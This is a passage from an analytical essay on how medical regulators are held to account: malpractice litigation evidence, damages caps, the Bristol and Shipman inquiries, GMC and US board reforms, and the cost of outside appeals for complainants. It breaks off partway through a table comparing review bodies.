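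*The safety of inpatient health care* (Bates, Levine and Salmasian, 2023) reviewed about 2,800 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nearly a quarter of the patients had an adverse event, about 7 percent had one that the reviewers thought preventable, and about 1 percent had a preventable event that was serious or worse. Fierce Healthcare notes that the Harvard team used narrower criteria for its 1984 figures, while the 2023 paper also counted injuries that only required extra monitoring, so the sixfold difference in rates does not mean that hospitals had become six times as dangerous. Preventable injuries are also not necessarily caused by negligence.

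The number of paid claims against American doctors fell by 75 percent over the twenty years to 2022. Safer care may explain some of this fall but, given the Massachusetts results, probably not most of it. If most of the fall has another cause, an injured patient is less likely to be paid now than twenty years ago. Meanwhile, the largest awards have grown. The Doctors Company's *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising* puts the average of the 50 largest verdicts at $32.6 million in 2022 and $50 million in 2025.

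### Doctors with several paid claims

Lawsuits miss most negligent injuries, but the successful ones reveal quite a lot about particular doctors. Stanford Law School's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims* (2016) reports an earlier study by Studdert's team, in which 1 percent of American doctors accounted for 32 percent of the claims paid between 2005 and 2014.

That figure is a little less striking than it sounds, because only 6 percent of doctors had any paid claim in that decade. A small minority would have accounted for all the claims even if claims had fallen on doctors at random. The 2019 study allows a better test because it gives the full distribution for 480,894 doctors, who had 68,956 paid claims between 2003 and 2015. The last column of the table shows how many doctors we would expect in each row if all had been equally likely to have a claim (a Poisson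 distribution with a mean of 0.143).

| Paid claims | Actual number of doctors | Expected number if risk were equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 427,944 | 416,700 |
| 1 | 42,109 | 59,700 |
| 2 | 7,867 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 1,897 | 200 |
| 4 | 628 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 449 | fewer than 1 |

Bad luck can explain many of the doctors with two malpractice claims, but almost none of those with five. Specialty accounts for part of the difference, since neurosurgeons are about four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another paid claim. But *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), by Studdert's team, still found a strong pattern after adjusting for specialty and other characteristics. It put a doctor with three paid claims at a 24 percent chance of another within two years. According to a Northwestern University summary (2023), Hyman, Black and colleagues found that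 even one paid claim roughly quadruples the chance of another.

The 2019 study followed these doctors from 2008 to 2015. Nearly 93 percent of those with five or more paid claims kept practicing, though their odds of leaving medicine were 45 percent higher than those of doctors with none. They treated about 11 percent fewer Medicare patients and had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice, where a doctor has no partners to notice mistakes. Studdert told Medical Xpress (2019) that solo practice is the worst place for doctors who may endanger patients.

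They were no more likely than other doctors to move to another area or state, which surprised Studdert and colleagues, because journalists have often described bad doctors who cross state lines to start again. The researchers think the Data Bank probably helped, since hospitals have to check it before appointing anyone. One of the study's gaps is that it included few obstetricians, who face many lawsuits, because it tracked doctors through their Medicare bills.

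A court can make an insurer pay for a doctor's fifth negligent injury, but only a hospital or a medical board can stop him from operating on the next patient. Hospitals and boards receive or can look up every payment report, so lawsuits give them evidence that doesn't depend on colleagues speaking up. Few seem to use it well. Studdert's team wrote in 2016 that, in their experience, few institutions knew how claims and complaints were distributed among their doctors. Studdert hoped that hospitals would retrain doctors with repeated claims and supervise them more closely, instead of pushing them out and making them "someone else's problem".

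### What happens when suing pays less

A damages cap limits what a patient can win without changing what doctors are supposed to do. If the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful, care should get worse after a state adopts a cap.

Most research concerns caps on noneconomic damages, which compensate for harms such as pain. Frakes and Jena report that these damages make up more than half of a typical malpractice award, and that nearly 30 states cap them. Suppose a retired woman is owed $50,000 for medical bills and $400,000 for pain. A $250,000 cap reduces her award from $450,000 to $300,000, and her lawyer's one-third fee from $150,000 to $100,000. With these smaller amounts at stake, some cases are no longer worth bringing.

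Caps can test deterrence only if they reduce the threat of liability. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted the results from studies that followed states over time. For these caps and for malpractice reform in general, ten results showed a lower risk of claims, lower premiums or less worry about lawsuits, three showed no clear effect, and none showed an increase. Frakes and Jena are less convinced, and note that researchers have not consistently found fewer lawsuits after caps.

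*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that caps harm patients. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black compared the change in hospital injuries in these five states with the change in states that did not adopt a cap during that period. This method, called difference-in-differences, follows the same logic as Law and Hansen's study of medical boards. They counted injuries using the Patient Safety Indicators, federal measures that identify probably avoidable harm from hospital billing records.

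Injuries rose in the states with caps, relative to the others. Jotwell's review of a 2015 draft puts the increase at 10 to 15 percent across a broad range of injuries, compared with 26 other states. The increase was gradual, as we would expect if doctors and hospitals slowly became less careful, and it was similar across states and types of injury. Deaths did not noticeably increase.

Zabinski and Black acknowledge that something else may have changed in those five states at the same time. Hospitals might also record more injuries when they have less fear of lawsuits, and billing records show only the injuries that hospitals record. In that case, some of the increase would come from better record-keeping instead of worse care.

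Frakes and Jena ran a similar test with different measures and found that caps had no statistically significant effect on any of them. They used national hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008 to look at deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks, hospital stays that good outpatient care would have prevented, cancer screening, and injuries to mothers during childbirth. The estimates were fairly precise. At one end of the plausible range, states without a cap would have had only 2 percent fewer deaths from the selected conditions.

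Frakes and Jena then tested what happens when the legal standard changes. American courts used to compare doctors with others in the same area. During the study period, about 16 states switched to a national standard. This raised the standard for doctors in places where care was poor and lowered it in places where care was good. In the 2014 draft, quality improved substantially where the standard rose and did not fall where the standard was lowered. The version published in 2016 is more cautious, saying that treatment quality "may improve" after such a change. If they are right, raising the standard that courts apply does more for patients than increasing the penalty for falling below it.

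A review of 37 studies, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), also gives little support to the idea that liability deters poor care. Most of the studies showed no link between the risk of being sued and the quality or results of care. Of the 12 that used measures such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses. The review concludes that more liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. Frakes and Studdert co-wrote the review, so it is not entirely independent of their earlier work.

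*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, objects that it pooled studies of minor changes in state law, which doctors may hardly notice, with studies of premiums or numbers of claims. This could hide a real effect. Courtemanche and Garuccio raise a similar problem with their own count of more than 100 results, since a study that finds no effect may be too imprecise to detect one. They conclude that caps on noneconomic damages don't generally make patients worse off, though their list includes two studies besides Zabinski and Black's that found more harm after caps, one of them in childbirth. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded their work.

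Caps reduce liability only partly. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe two studies by Frakes and Gruber of active-duty members of the US armed forces, who can't sue the doctors who treat them on military bases for malpractice at all. The 2019 study found that doctors' immunity led to fewer diagnostic procedures and lower spending on hospital care. The 2020 study, of childbirth, found no evidence that immunity affected how mothers and babies fared. These studies are the closest thing the United States has to a test of abolishing malpractice suits, but most active-duty patients are young and fit, so the results are weaker evidence about frail patients who can die from a small mistake.

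These results conflict less than they first seem to. Several of the studies that found no effect looked at deaths, and Zabinski and Black also found no increase in deaths. The disagreement is about less serious injuries, where the evidence is mixed. I think the most these studies support is that making lawsuits less valuable has little or no effect on deaths and may somewhat increase nonfatal injuries. That is a weak result for a system whose main public justification is that it makes care safer. But most of these studies compare more liability with less, so they can't show that doctors would be equally careful if nobody could sue them.

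### Defensive medicine

Doctors have long complained that lawsuits make them practise defensively. Some order unnecessary tests so that nobody can accuse them of missing something, and others avoid risky procedures or patients. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* reports a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced a claim. About 36 percent said they now ordered more tests, and 22 percent said they avoided certain patients. These figures are self-reported, and doctors' dislike of being sued may have influenced their answers.

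Economists look for defensive medicine by checking whether doctors do less when the threat of a lawsuit falls, and whether patients suffer as a result. If patients do just as well, the missing care was probably unnecessary. Doctors used fewer heart procedures and antibiotics after caps on damages, mostly with no sign of harm, which is some evidence of defensive medicine. Frakes and Gruber's results for diagnostic procedures suggest the same.

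The evidence is less consistent for the two standard examples. Studies of scans and tests disagree, and one found that caps increased spending on imaging for Medicare patients. For caesareans and other intensive procedures in childbirth, Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten results in which malpractice reforms reduced their use, ten in which reforms increased it, and 30 with no clear effect. Military doctors who could not be sued performed more caesareans. One explanation for such increases is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits are more willing to choose treatments with uncertain benefits.

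Frakes and Jena's model offers a reason why liability could change how many tests doctors order without making care much safer. Doctors don't know exactly what a court will regard as customary, so they do a bit more than they think is necessary. An extra scan is easy to order and to show to a jury, but it does little for a patient with a fever whose surgeon won't come to examine her.

Savings on unnecessary care are a benefit of caps, but Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that a full assessment would also have to count the losses of malpractice victims. The retired woman in the example above loses $150,000 of her award, before her lawyer's share is deducted, even if every other patient in the state is better off.

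### Do lawsuits keep errors hidden?

Many experts think malpractice liability makes care more dangerous, according to Engstrom. A surgeon who admits a mistake gives the patient evidence to use against him, so he keeps quiet and his hospital learns nothing from the mistake. If so, more liability would lead to more injuries. Zabinski and Black found the opposite, though their results don't rule out some concealment.

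Doctors also stay silent for reasons other than the fear of being sued. The doctors in DesRoches's survey who had not reported an incompetent colleague mostly gave other reasons. Green's colleagues in Auckland took years to make his results public, although New Zealand had replaced most injury suits with a state compensation scheme in 1974. A lawsuit can also force information out. The patient's lawyer can demand the hospital's electronic log, which may be the only way for the patient to learn that her surgeon rewrote the notes.

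Honesty about errors may also protect doctors from claims better than they expect. Studdert and Hall offer greater openness about errors as one explanation for the fall in paid claims, since patients who get an explanation may be less inclined to sue. Some American hospitals now run communication-and-resolution programmes, where staff tell patients about an error, apologise, and offer compensation where it is due. The evidence for these programmes is still thin. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* (2024) found 18 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of them on these programmes. Of the 18, 14 compared figures before and after a change, with no control group. Paid claims were falling nationwide anyway, so a hospital could have seen a large drop after starting such a programme even if the programme had no effect.

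## Professional powers that the state can take back

The medical profession governs itself only under a charter that the state granted, so a legislature can change the regulator itself, whereas a malpractice suit deals with one doctor and one patient. The legislature can abolish the regulator, but more often it transfers a single power, such as hearing disciplinary cases, to another body or changes who sits on the regulator. It can also make the regulator's legal protection conditional, so that people can sue it unless, for example, a state official reviews its decisions.

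A regulator has little reason to fear abolition, even though it sounds like the worst of these threats. If Parliament abolished the GMC, somebody would still have to keep a register of about 400,000 doctors, tell hospitals which of them may work, and take over hundreds of unfinished investigations. No other body is ready to do this, and a new one would probably have to hire many of the GMC's staff. In the DeMarzo model, the self-regulator worked harder only because the government really would have stepped in. A government with no replacement ready is much less able to influence a regulator by threatening to abolish it.

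A threat to take away one power is more believable than a threat to take them all, because it costs the state less to carry out. A new tribunal needs panel members, lawyers and hearing rooms, and it can open while the old regulator continues to keep the register. But the profession also loses less, so the threat may change its behaviour less.

American states took back power over their medical boards piece by piece in the 1970s and 1980s, when malpractice insurance became expensive and hard to get. According to *State Medical Boards and the New Corporate Order* (2003), the states put consumers on the boards, gave medical societies less say in choosing the physician members, and tightened control through budgets and reporting rules. Doctors still held a majority on each board. The British state eventually went further, after two scandals.

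### Bristol

The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at the hospital between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. The death rate for this age group was probably double the rate in England as a whole. Some of the clinicians attributed the difference to having sicker patients, but the inquiry's experts found that this could not explain it.

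The Bristol inquiry described dedicated staff in a hospital with a "club culture", where a few individuals had too much control and people who raised concerns struggled to be heard. It did not blame bad people, and it did not blame a lack of money, because other units had the same shortages. The doctors recorded deaths, sent yearly returns to a national register and got national figures back, so they could have seen how Bristol compared.

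Nobody outside the hospital had the job of acting on those figures. A national advisory group on specialist services thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring quality, while the College thought the advisory group or the hospital was. The inquiry declined to call the external monitoring inadequate because "there was, in truth, no such system". The GMC did not strike off the senior surgeon and the hospital's chief executive, who was also a doctor, until 1998.

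Sir Donald Irvine, the GMC's president at the time, defended self-regulation to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry. He accepted that it needed to improve, but thought critics had to show, with evidence, that an alternative would protect the public better. Critics can hardly pass that test, because a regulator that doesn't exist yet has no track record. His test also leaves out changing one part of the system at a time.

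The inquiry recommended changes of that smaller kind. It wanted independent outsiders to monitor hospitals' results over time, and compulsory revalidation, in which health professionals regularly show that they are still fit to practise. The Professional Standards Authority's *The Bristol Inquiry* (2021) traces the authority's predecessor to the inquiry's recommendations. The inquiry also wanted to abolish negligence lawsuits over medical care, because it thought they discouraged openness, but Parliament has not done so.

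### Shipman

Harold Shipman was a family doctor who worked alone in Hyde, near Manchester. In January 2000 a jury convicted him of murdering 15 patients with injections of diamorphine, a strong painkiller. The UK Government's *Learning from tragedy, keeping patients safe* (2007) puts the total at around 250. The Independent reported that the GMC had let him keep practising after a 1976 conviction for drug offences, which followed his addiction to the opioid pethidine.

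The public inquiry, chaired by the judge Dame Janet Smith, cleared the GMC of direct blame for Shipman's murders because, according to The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog*, the GMC never had enough information to discover them. Other people had seen warning signs. Two colleagues noticed Shipman using diamorphine for a condition that did not call for it, but told nobody. A doctor from a neighbouring practice, who countersigned Shipman's cremation certificates, noticed how many of his patients were dying, but the authorities did not take such concerns seriously until Shipman forged a victim's will.

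Smith was nevertheless very critical of the GMC in her fifth report, published in December 2004. After examining 23 years of its disciplinary procedures, she concluded that it had "to a very significant degree, acted in the interests of doctors". She found that many doctors thought the GMC existed to represent them. According to the UK Government's summary of her findings, the GMC tended to give more weight to treating doctors fairly than to protecting patients when it had to choose between the two.

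Part of her criticism was about the GMC's structure. According to the Health Professions Council's *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005), the GMC chose the members of the panels that judged doctors, trained them, gave them guidance, audited their decisions, called them in to discuss decisions it disagreed with, and could dismiss them. It also investigated the cases they judged. Coke had objected to a similar combination of roles in 1610.

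Yet Smith left the GMC in charge of fitness to practise, with one large exception, the final hearing. She thought that the GMC had started to reform, that a new body would be hard to set up, and that licensing, revalidation and discipline belonged together. The Shipman Inquiry's *Recommendations* (2005) called for an independent body to appoint and train the panels and run the hearings. It also called for an outside commissioner to review decisions to close complaints, direct accountability to Parliament, and an independent review of the new procedures within three to four years.

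Two of the 109 recommendations begin "In the event that the GMC retains control of the adjudication stage", so Smith evidently thought ministers might reject her main proposal. The report prompted the government to look at the whole system. In early 2005, as Dyer reported in *GMC must protect patients says government minister*, the health secretary ordered a review of the GMC's role. The GMC accepted in *Building on the GMC's achievements* that its processes needed further changes. The Health Professions Council, which regulated other occupations, thought some of Smith's proposals would in effect end profession-led self-regulation.

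### The end of the doctors' majority

The Privy Council's *General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2002* had already cut the GMC's council from 104 members to 35, effective July 2003. Doctors elected 19 of the 35, a majority, while 14 were nominated and two were appointed. Smith recommended that elected doctors should no longer have a majority on their own, a narrower change than the lay majority The Independent reported she wanted.

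The government ended the elections. From January 2009 the council had 24 members, half of them doctors and half lay people, all appointed by an outside commission. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2008* (2008) justifies this mainly on the grounds that people might think a council with a majority of doctors, elected by doctors, would favour doctors, and that this suspicion could undermine trust in it. That is a fair argument about legitimacy, but it isn't evidence that appointed members would make stricter decisions.

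The Department of Health received only 35 responses to its consultation, and 62 percent opposed the new composition, many because they wanted a professional majority. But the GMC broadly agreed to the change, perhaps because it feared losing more or because its leaders had come to agree with the critics. The first explanation fits the DeMarzo model. The council has since shrunk to 12, and the GMC's *Council, affiliates and co-opted members* lists six doctors and six lay members.

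Reducing the number of council members may have mattered as much as changing who they were. The Department of Health wanted smaller councils that worked more like company boards, setting strategy and overseeing the staff. The council does not decide whether to strike off our surgeon, so changing its membership affects his case only indirectly, through the people it hires and the guidance it approves.

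### How far the tribunals are separate

In 2008 Parliament accepted Smith's proposal for a fully independent judge of disciplinary cases and legislated for an Office of the Health Professions Adjudicator to take over the GMC's hearings. A new government dropped the plan in 2010, largely because of the cost, and the Office never heard a case. So a threat to remove even some of a profession's powers is less credible than it looks if the government would have to build the replacement from nothing.

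The GMC set up its own version instead. According to the Gosport Independent Panel's *Appendix 1*, the GMC held the hearings itself until the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service began work in June 2012. The service gained a statutory basis in 2015. Under *Establishment of the MPTS as a committee of the General Medical Council*, no member of the GMC's council may belong to the committee that runs the service, and doctors may not form a majority on it. An official who acts for the service may not act for the GMC's registrar at the same time.

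But the service is still a committee of the GMC. The GMC writes the rules on the service's membership, and the service's chair is legally an officer of the GMC. The people judging our surgeon do not work for the people accusing him, which addresses Smith's most serious objection, but the arrangement is weaker than what she recommended.

The reforms also came slowly. The GMC learned in 2000 of concerns at Gosport War Memorial Hospital, where staff had given hundreds of mostly elderly patients opioids without medical justification. It brought only one doctor, Jane Barton, to a hearing, which ran from 2009 to 2010. The GMC's committees and rules changed fundamentally during the investigation.

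Most of the public argument concerned the council and the hearings, but very few complaints reach a hearing, and an independent tribunal does not help a patient whose complaint is closed at triage. Smith noted in her report that GMC administrative staff closed 65 percent of complaints in 2003. In 2025, staff closed 90 percent at triage, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the number and kind of complaints have changed.

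### The North Carolina dentists

In the United States, federal antitrust law is another way to control a professional board. It forbids competitors to work together to shut out rivals. State governments are exempt when they regulate, under the doctrine of state-action immunity, and professional boards had long relied on that exemption.

In 1988, the Supreme Court held in Timothy Patrick's suit over peer review in Astoria that the state-action exemption from antitrust law did not protect the doctors who had judged him, because Oregon did not actively supervise their decisions. Those doctors sat on a private hospital committee, so state boards could still argue that the ruling did not apply to them. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) largely ruled out that argument.

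Six of the North Carolina board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The other two were a dental hygienist and a consumer. By about 2003, non-dentists had begun to whiten teeth in salons and shopping malls for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, and most of them were more worried about the low prices than about harm to customers.

State law did not say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry. If the board thought so, it could ask a court to stop the whiteners. Instead, from 2006 it sent them at least 47 letters on official paper telling them to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also wrote to shopping malls that rented space to the whiteners. The letters drove the whiteners out of the market, although no judge had decided whether they had broken the law.

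The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, brought a case against the board in 2010 and ordered it to stop sending the letters. The board argued that it was exempt from antitrust law because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that when a controlling number of a board's decision makers are active in the market they regulate, the board is exempt only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the board carries out that policy.

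The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decision as well as the procedure, have the power to veto or change it, and not be a competitor in the same market. It does not have to watch the board every day, but the mere possibility that the state might step in is not enough. This is stricter than the DeMarzo model, where a government can keep a self-regulator honest without ever investigating anyone. The court had a practical reason to require actual review, since an official who never reviews a decision can't easily show that it was the state's.

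In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the board was a state agency because North Carolina had created it and given it its powers. He also thought the new test was vague, because the court did not say how many members make a "controlling number", or whether a dentist who doesn't whiten teeth competes with people who do. The majority was more worried that practitioners would confuse their own interests with the public's, which is a serious danger when a board can define its competitors' work as a crime.

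The two obvious ways for states to comply were to put practitioners in a minority on their boards or to appoint a real supervisor. Medical boards outside Rhode Island still have professional majorities, so few states can have chosen the first option for doctors. Several added supervision. In 2015, Oklahoma's governor ordered boards to send certain decisions to the attorney general for review. Georgia gave its governor power over licensing boards' rules in 2016, and Mississippi set up a commission of elected officials to review boards' rules in 2017. Other states did little and accepted the risk of a lawsuit.

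Teladoc, a company that offers consultations by telephone and video, soon brought such a lawsuit against the Texas medical board over its rule that generally required doctors to see patients in person before prescribing. In December 2015 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because he was not persuaded that the state actively supervised the board. Texas changed its law on remote consultations in 2017, and the dispute ended.

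The ruling protects people in Thomas Bonham's position, whose competitors want them out of the market, but it doesn't help patients when a board is too lenient with a bad doctor. A board that lets our surgeon keep his licence has not shut out a competitor, so the patient can't use antitrust law against it. The FTC's staff advised in 2015 that disciplining a single practitioner will not usually harm competition either.

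### Auditors and the colleges of British Columbia

American auditors lost their powers much faster than British doctors did. Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors, but the companies pay them. Before 2002, the profession's own association wrote the auditing standards, and the large firms reviewed one another's work. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half for services other than the audit. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. A few weeks later, Andersen published a main competitor Deloitte's favourable review of its work.

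In July 2002, after a second huge accounting fraud, this one at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes the auditing standards for listed companies, inspects the firms that audit them, and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules and budget. The profession kept its association, control of the standards for private companies, and much of its influence over state licensing.

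One reason Congress could act quickly was that a partial replacement already existed. The Commission had held legal authority over listed companies' accounts since the 1930s but had mostly left the auditing standards to the profession. The Commission's authority also makes the new board easier to abolish. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to close the board and give its work to the Commission, but the proposal did not survive in the Senate.

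The Canadian province of British Columbia took longer and had no comparable disaster. Professional bodies called colleges license and discipline health workers there, and each college's members used to elect most of its board. In 2018 the health minister asked Harry Cayton, a former head of Britain's PSA, to investigate the college that regulated dentists. Cayton criticised how the college governed itself and also recommended replacing the law that covered all the colleges.

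The province began merging the colleges in 2020 and had reduced them from about 20 to six by June 2024. It passed the Health Professions and Occupations Act in November 2022 and later set it to take effect on 1 April 2026. The Act replaces board elections with appointments, divides the seats equally between professionals and the public, puts a superintendent over the colleges, and moves disciplinary hearings to independent panels. This is close to what Smith had recommended for British doctors. Some doctors objected that the Act gives the minister too much control. That worry is more serious here than in the UK because the minister appoints the boards.

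The auditors lost whole functions to a new body, while the British Columbia colleges kept most of their work but lost control over who governs them and who hears their cases. Neither government had to replace everything at once.

### Boards with an expiry date

Many American states try to make abolition credible by making it automatic. Under a sunset law, a board ceases to exist on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and most states passed their own within a few years. In Texas, which reviews most agencies about every 12 years, staff study each agency and publish recommendations. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public then holds hearings and proposes a bill to renew the agency, usually with changes, or to let it expire.

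A profession can normally protect its board by blocking any bill to abolish it, but under a sunset law it needs the legislature to pass a bill renewing the board. Even so, legislatures rarely end a licensing system. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had removed an occupation's licensing requirement.

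The Texas Medical Board nearly expired in 2017. The leader of the state Senate held up the bill to renew it in order to force votes on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use, and the legislature's regular session ended without a renewal. Without the board, Texas would have had no body to license or discipline its doctors. The governor called a special session, and legislators gave the board two more years.

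A medical board that watched this would learn that the state can't do without it. Sunset review probably has more effect through the renewal bill, which legislators can use to add public members, change procedures or demand better records. The expiry date then works as a deadline for partial reform. The quality of the review also depends on the legislators who run it, and they hear regularly from organised medicine but seldom from patients whose complaints led to no action.

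### Did discipline change?

For doctors, nobody seems to have measured this properly. The British reforms came too close together for a simple before-and-after comparison. The GMC adopted new procedures in late 2004, lowered its standard of proof from the criminal to the civil one in 2008, lost its elected members in 2009 and separated its tribunals in 2012. If panels struck off more doctors afterwards, the reason could be any of these changes or a change in the cases that reached them. Allensworth and Gallagher found British tribunals tougher than Tennessee's board, but they coded recent decisions, so their study doesn't show whether the old GMC panels were more lenient. Applying their method to decisions from before and after 2012 could answer the question.

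The American evidence is suggestive at best. The eightfold rise in discipline that Law and Hansen described came after states began weakening medical societies' control over appointments, but other outside pressures on doctors were growing too. No published study appears to test whether the North Carolina ruling or sunset reviews changed how boards treat bad doctors. British Columbia's new system is too recent to judge.

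The best evidence comes from auditing. Some countries, including China, refused to let the new American board inspect their audit firms, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients appeared to manipulate profits less. Auditors may have given some of the extra warnings to protect themselves, as doctors do when they practice defensive medicine, but that would not explain why their clients' accounts also seemed to improve.

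Audit firms also seemed to take the inspections seriously. In 2018 prosecutors charged former KPMG partners and former employees of the board over leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty. The lists were useful for cheating because the board looked for bad audits itself, whereas a disciplinary tribunal for doctors, even an independent one, hears only the cases that someone sends it.

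## What cheap outside appeal means and whether it keeps a regulator honest

If GMC staff close the complaint about the surgeon who nicked his patient's bowel and rewrote the notes, no tribunal will hear the case unless somebody can make the GMC look at it again. If patients could easily take closed cases to an outsider, the GMC would have to consider that possibility whenever it closed one. This is the idea behind the claim that self-regulation stays honest only while outside appeal is cheap.

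The claim rests on four premises:

1. A profession that judges its own members drifts towards leniency.
2. Internal reform alone does not stop the drift.
3. Outside review stops it only if injured people can set the review in motion.
4. Injured people do that only when it is cheap.

Cheap outside appeal could help a great deal to keep a regulator honest, even if it is not the only way to do so. Inspections or better funding might also work.

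### Testing the premises

Good evidence supports the first premise as a description of how professions behave when nobody is pressing them. In 1961 the AMA's own committee blamed the boards' reluctance more than their lack of means, and in 2004 Dame Janet Smith found that the GMC had largely acted in doctors' interests. But "drifts" suggests that leniency keeps growing, whereas American boards disciplined doctors about eight times as often in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s.

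The second premise is hard to test because professions rarely reform themselves without outside pressure. The GMC separated its tribunals from its investigators after two public inquiries and an Act of Parliament that would have taken the hearings away from it. Law and Hansen thought that lawsuits, journalists and insurers had caused the rise in discipline of American doctors. Outside pressure can evidently start reform, but these cases can't show that a profession would never reform without it.

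The third premise is false as it stands. The PSA reads tribunal decisions without waiting for a patient to ask, and the American audit board chooses which audits to inspect. Some victims also can't complain. Shipman's victims were dead, and the women in Green's study did not know they had anything to complain about.

A weaker version is more plausible. The PSA reads cases only from the tribunal decision onward, so it doesn't read the complaints that GMC staff close at triage, of which there were 12,146 in 2025. The complainant may be the only person outside the GMC who knows that such a complaint exists.

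An auditor could do part of the complainant's job. If staff had wrongly closed about 5 percent of those files, an auditor who reread 400 at random could estimate the share to within about two percentage points. The PSA has audited samples of closed cases in the past. But a complainant can appeal her own case, whereas an audit would reopen it only if it happened to be in the sample.

### What an appeal costs

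Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what "cheap" covers. A patient in England whose complaint the GMC has closed can first ask the GMC to reconsider. *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) describes this power, known as Rule 12, which covers decisions not to investigate a doctor or not to send one to a tribunal. A request costs her little, but the GMC is then reviewing its own decision.

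Her outside route is judicial review. A High Court judge decides whether the GMC acted lawfully and rationally and, if it did not, usually sends the complaint back. The loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, so she could owe tens of thousands of pounds. She also has to apply promptly, and within three months at most, while she may still be recovering from a second operation.

The patient also needs evidence. The hospital's electronic log would show when the surgeon changed the notes, but the GMC may never have asked for it, and the patient may not know such logs exist. She would probably need a doctor to explain why a fever after bowel surgery is dangerous.

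Complaining can also expose her to harm. She may need more care at the same hospital and worry about how the staff will treat her. A junior doctor who reports the surgeon risks more, because the surgeon may influence his next job. In its response to the government's consultation, the Professional Standards Authority (2026) cited research suggesting that the complaints process can add to patients' trauma, and that some groups find it harder to use than others.

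Any one of these barriers can be enough to stop a patient from appealing, so removing one may achieve little if the others stay high. For example, making appeals free does little to help a patient who has never heard of the log.

### Doctors can go to court, but complainants mostly can't

A doctor who loses at a tribunal has a much easier route, which is to appeal to the High Court within 28 days. The court can replace the tribunal's decision with its own. He can also challenge temporary restrictions while the GMC is still investigating. Fitness to Practise News' *High Court overturns GMC interim restrictions on doctor over private relationship allegations* (2026) reports that the court overturned one doctor's restrictions because the tribunal had not established a sufficient basis for them.

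A patient who thinks a tribunal was too lenient has to rely on an institution to appeal for her. Solicitors Journal's *GMC v Sathyanath* describes a case in which the tribunal found that, during a consultation in 2022, a GP's hand went under a patient's underwear and touched her pubic area. He accepted that he had not asked for her consent or offered her a chaperone. The tribunal decided that the examination was clinically indicated and that the touching was not sexually motivated, and gave him a warning.

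The GMC appealed and won in 2026. Mr Justice Morris held that the tribunal had asked the wrong question. Nobody disputed that the patient needed a groin examination. The tribunal had to decide whether there was a clinical reason for the touching it had found, and it had overlooked the doctor's own evidence that there was none. The judge sent the question of sexual motivation to a new panel, four years after the consultation. The appeal happened because the GMC agreed with the patient that the tribunal was wrong. If GMC staff had closed her complaint in 2022, there would have been no tribunal decision for anyone to appeal.

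American complainants are usually in a similar position. In *Linda R. S. v. Richard D.* (1973), the US Supreme Court said that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else, and courts have generally taken a similar view of professional discipline. Some states let complainants ask the board to reconsider, but the board still decides.

There is a fair reason for treating the two sides differently. The surgeon could lose his living, while the patient is legally a witness and can sue for her injury. But this difference also gives the regulator a reason to be lenient. Suppose a board cares only about avoiding reversals, and thinks there is a probability $q$ that the surgeon forged his notes. If it disciplines an innocent surgeon, he gets the decision overturned with probability $a$. If it clears a guilty one, the patient gets the decision overturned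 with probability $b$. Discipline carries the lower risk of reversal only when

$q > \dfrac{a}{a+b}$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 50 percent, the board will discipline the doctor whenever it thinks he is more likely guilty than not, which is the standard of proof the GMC uses. If the patient's chance is only 5 percent, the board will want to be 91 percent sure. Raising her chance to 25 percent would lower this to 67 percent. Real board members care about more than reversals, so the exact figures aren't reliable, but the formula shows why even an appeal that patients seldom win could change how a board treats doubtful cases.

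### Three working designs

Ontario, New Zealand and the UK have each reduced the cost of outside review, in different ways.

| Body | Who can start a review | What the body can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's Health Professions Appeal and Review Board | The complainant or the doctor | Send a complaint back, or order the doctors' college to take further steps | Can't review the outcome of a disciplinary hearing |
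| New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner | Anyone | Investigate, find a breach of patients' rights, refer a case for possible prosecution | Nobody can appeal against the commissioner's decisions on the merits |
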